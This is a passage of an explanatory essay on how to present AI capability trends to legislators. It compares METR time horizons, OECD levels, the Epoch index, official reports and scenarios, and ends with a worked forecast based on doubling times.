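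Longer time horizons also don't translate directly into saved time. The Star describes a controlled trial by METR in 2025 in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they were 19% slower. Evidently, people who use AI every day can misjudge even its present effect on their own work. In early 2026, METR estimated that the tools were speeding developers up by about 20%.

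### Levels and index points

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators describe nine abilities, such as language, vision and problem solving, on five-level scales where level 5 is full human ability. In the first edition, the best language models were at level 3. A legislator can compare the description of a level with a real job, which is hard to do with a percentage.

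However, the numbered levels show only an order, and readers may wrongly take level 3 of 5 to mean 60% of the way. The step from 3 to 4 may be much harder than the step from 2 to 3, and AI can improve greatly without reaching the next level's description. Readers can't forecast progress from a single edition, and even two would show only that a level had changed, not how soon the next change will come.

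METR's grades for how well AI models design evaluations have the same limitation. According to Newsroom America, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Readers can tell that AI improved but have no way to extrapolate when it will be "clearly above".

With the Epoch Capabilities Index, readers have the opposite difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

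log-odds of the score = α × (ability − difficulty)

where α reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. From many models and benchmarks, Epoch AI works out the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. This lets it follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. But the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. On the current scale, Claude Fable 5's score of 162 is 8% higher than GPT-5's, and a reader could easily take that to mean "8% better", which has no meaning on a scale without a true zero.

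Since the acceleration in 2024, the index has risen by roughly the same number of points each year. People extend straight lines fairly well, so they could probably forecast the index better than they could forecast time horizons on a linear axis. But they wouldn't know what another 15 points would enable AI to do. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining many benchmarks into one measure.

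### Annual reports and side-by-side outputs

Official reports put scores into context, but they go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives dated results and doubling times, so a reader can estimate the pace of progress as well as the current level. It reports that models completed about 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. A reader who adds another 40 points will expect 90% next time, but can't extend the trend much further because the scale stops at 100%. Doubling times can also go out of date, and the institute later revised its figure for cyber tasks.

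The International AI Safety Report 2026 explains in prose where AI is strong and where it still fails, which should discourage readers from inferring general ability from one success. It appeared in February 2026, so by early December its information is at least ten months old. At a doubling time of 131 days, software time horizons grow about fivefold in that period. Printing a dated doubling time in the report would let readers adjust for its age, provided that the pace has not changed.

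Companies sometimes show progress by printing successive models' answers side by side, using prompts the companies chose themselves. OpenAI has done this with the same prompts from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Anyone can see that GPT-1 wrote near-nonsense and that later models write fluently. Lay readers have trouble seeing improvement beyond fluency, though, because judging a proof or a large program takes expertise. Side-by-side answers may therefore give them the impression that AI stopped improving at the point where they could no longer judge it.

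### Scenarios

Scenarios help people think through what a given pace of AI progress would mean, but they can't show what the pace will be. In exercises for officials, participants typically play governments and companies while the organisers announce what AI can do in each round. Participants may discover that they would have to make a decision within weeks, but the pace of progress in the exercise comes from the organisers' assumptions. If the exercise is vivid, those assumptions may seem more probable than they are. The Dutch politicians who judged a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts made a related error.

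The most widely discussed written scenario is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and cites the project's own assessment that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam, however, calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI. Both can be right, because Naam compares only task lengths and uses everyday company work as the standard, while the scenario has been too cautious about other things, such as company revenue.

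Readers can also misunderstand what kind of forecast the scenario is. Todd notes that it describes the course its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. If powerful AI might arrive soon but might also take decades, the single most likely year can be well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. A minister who treats the scenario as a middle estimate will expect everything too early. Running an exercise twice, once at a slower pace and once at a faster one, might prevent this mistake, though nobody appears to have tested this.

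### One trend, four briefings

Suppose an adviser at the end of January 2026 wants to help a legislator forecast the longest software time horizon in late November 2026, a year after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The adviser could present the trend in four ways. The forecasts in the table are calculated from the figures, but which of them people would make is an inference from experiments on other subjects.

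| Presentation | What the legislator reads | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 5.3 hours | None without a guess about the pace |
| Dated series | 4 minutes in March 2023, 3.5 hours in August 2025, 5.3 hours in November 2025 | 11 hours by repeating the last gain; 27 hours by multiplying at the average pace |
| Doubling time | 5.3 hours, doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
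| Range | 5.3 hours, doubling every 196, 131 or 89 days | 19, 37 or 91 hours |

With the single score, the legislator has nothing to extrapolate from and will probably stay close to 5 hours or rely on a hunch. The dated series gives evidence of the pace, but the legislator has to notice that the figures grow by multiplication. People seldom fully recognize this, and adding more figures did not help in the experiments by Wagenaar and Timmers.

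The doubling time gives the legislator most of what they need to extrapolate. For an estimate a year ahead, they can round 131 days to four months and double three times, from 5 hours to 10, 20 and 40. They can also estimate when AI will reach a 40-hour working week, which is after nearly three doublings, or about twelve and a half months. In the Swiss epidemic experiment, people did well on both kinds of question when they knew the doubling time. But if the pace changes, these precise estimates will be wrong.

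Only the range shows how much the forecast depends on the pace of growth, and it lets the legislator consider whether a policy would make sense at both 19 and 91 hours. The adviser should explain that the three doubling times come from models since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. Without that explanation, readers may assume that the middle one is the most likely or that the outer two are limits. All three are based on continued growth, so the adviser should add a case in which it slows or stops.

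The starting value is uncertain too. At the middle pace alone, METR's range for Opus 4.5 would give forecasts from 20 to 84 hours. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the middle pace, a 20% error in the starting value shifts a forecast date by about six weeks, far less than the choice between the three doubling times does.

By November, according to the report Faisal relays, the best models could complete tasks about a working week long. That is close to the 37 hours forecast from the doubling time and near the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable. One success also doesn't prove that the middle pace was the right choice. But the example shows how much presentation can matter, since a legislator who expected the last gain to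 repeat would have predicted 11 hours.

An adviser could combine the useful parts in a few sentences:

In METR's tests on software tasks, the best AI system of November 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 5 hours, up from 4 minutes in March 2023. This task length has doubled about every four months since 2023. If that continues, it will reach nearly 40 hours in November 2026. It would reach about 20 hours at the slower pace since 2019, or about 90 at the faster pace since 2024. Growth could also stall. The task lengths are much shorter for 80% success, or for work that is hard to check.

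Researchers could test this paragraph against each of the four simpler versions by assigning them at random to legislators' staff.
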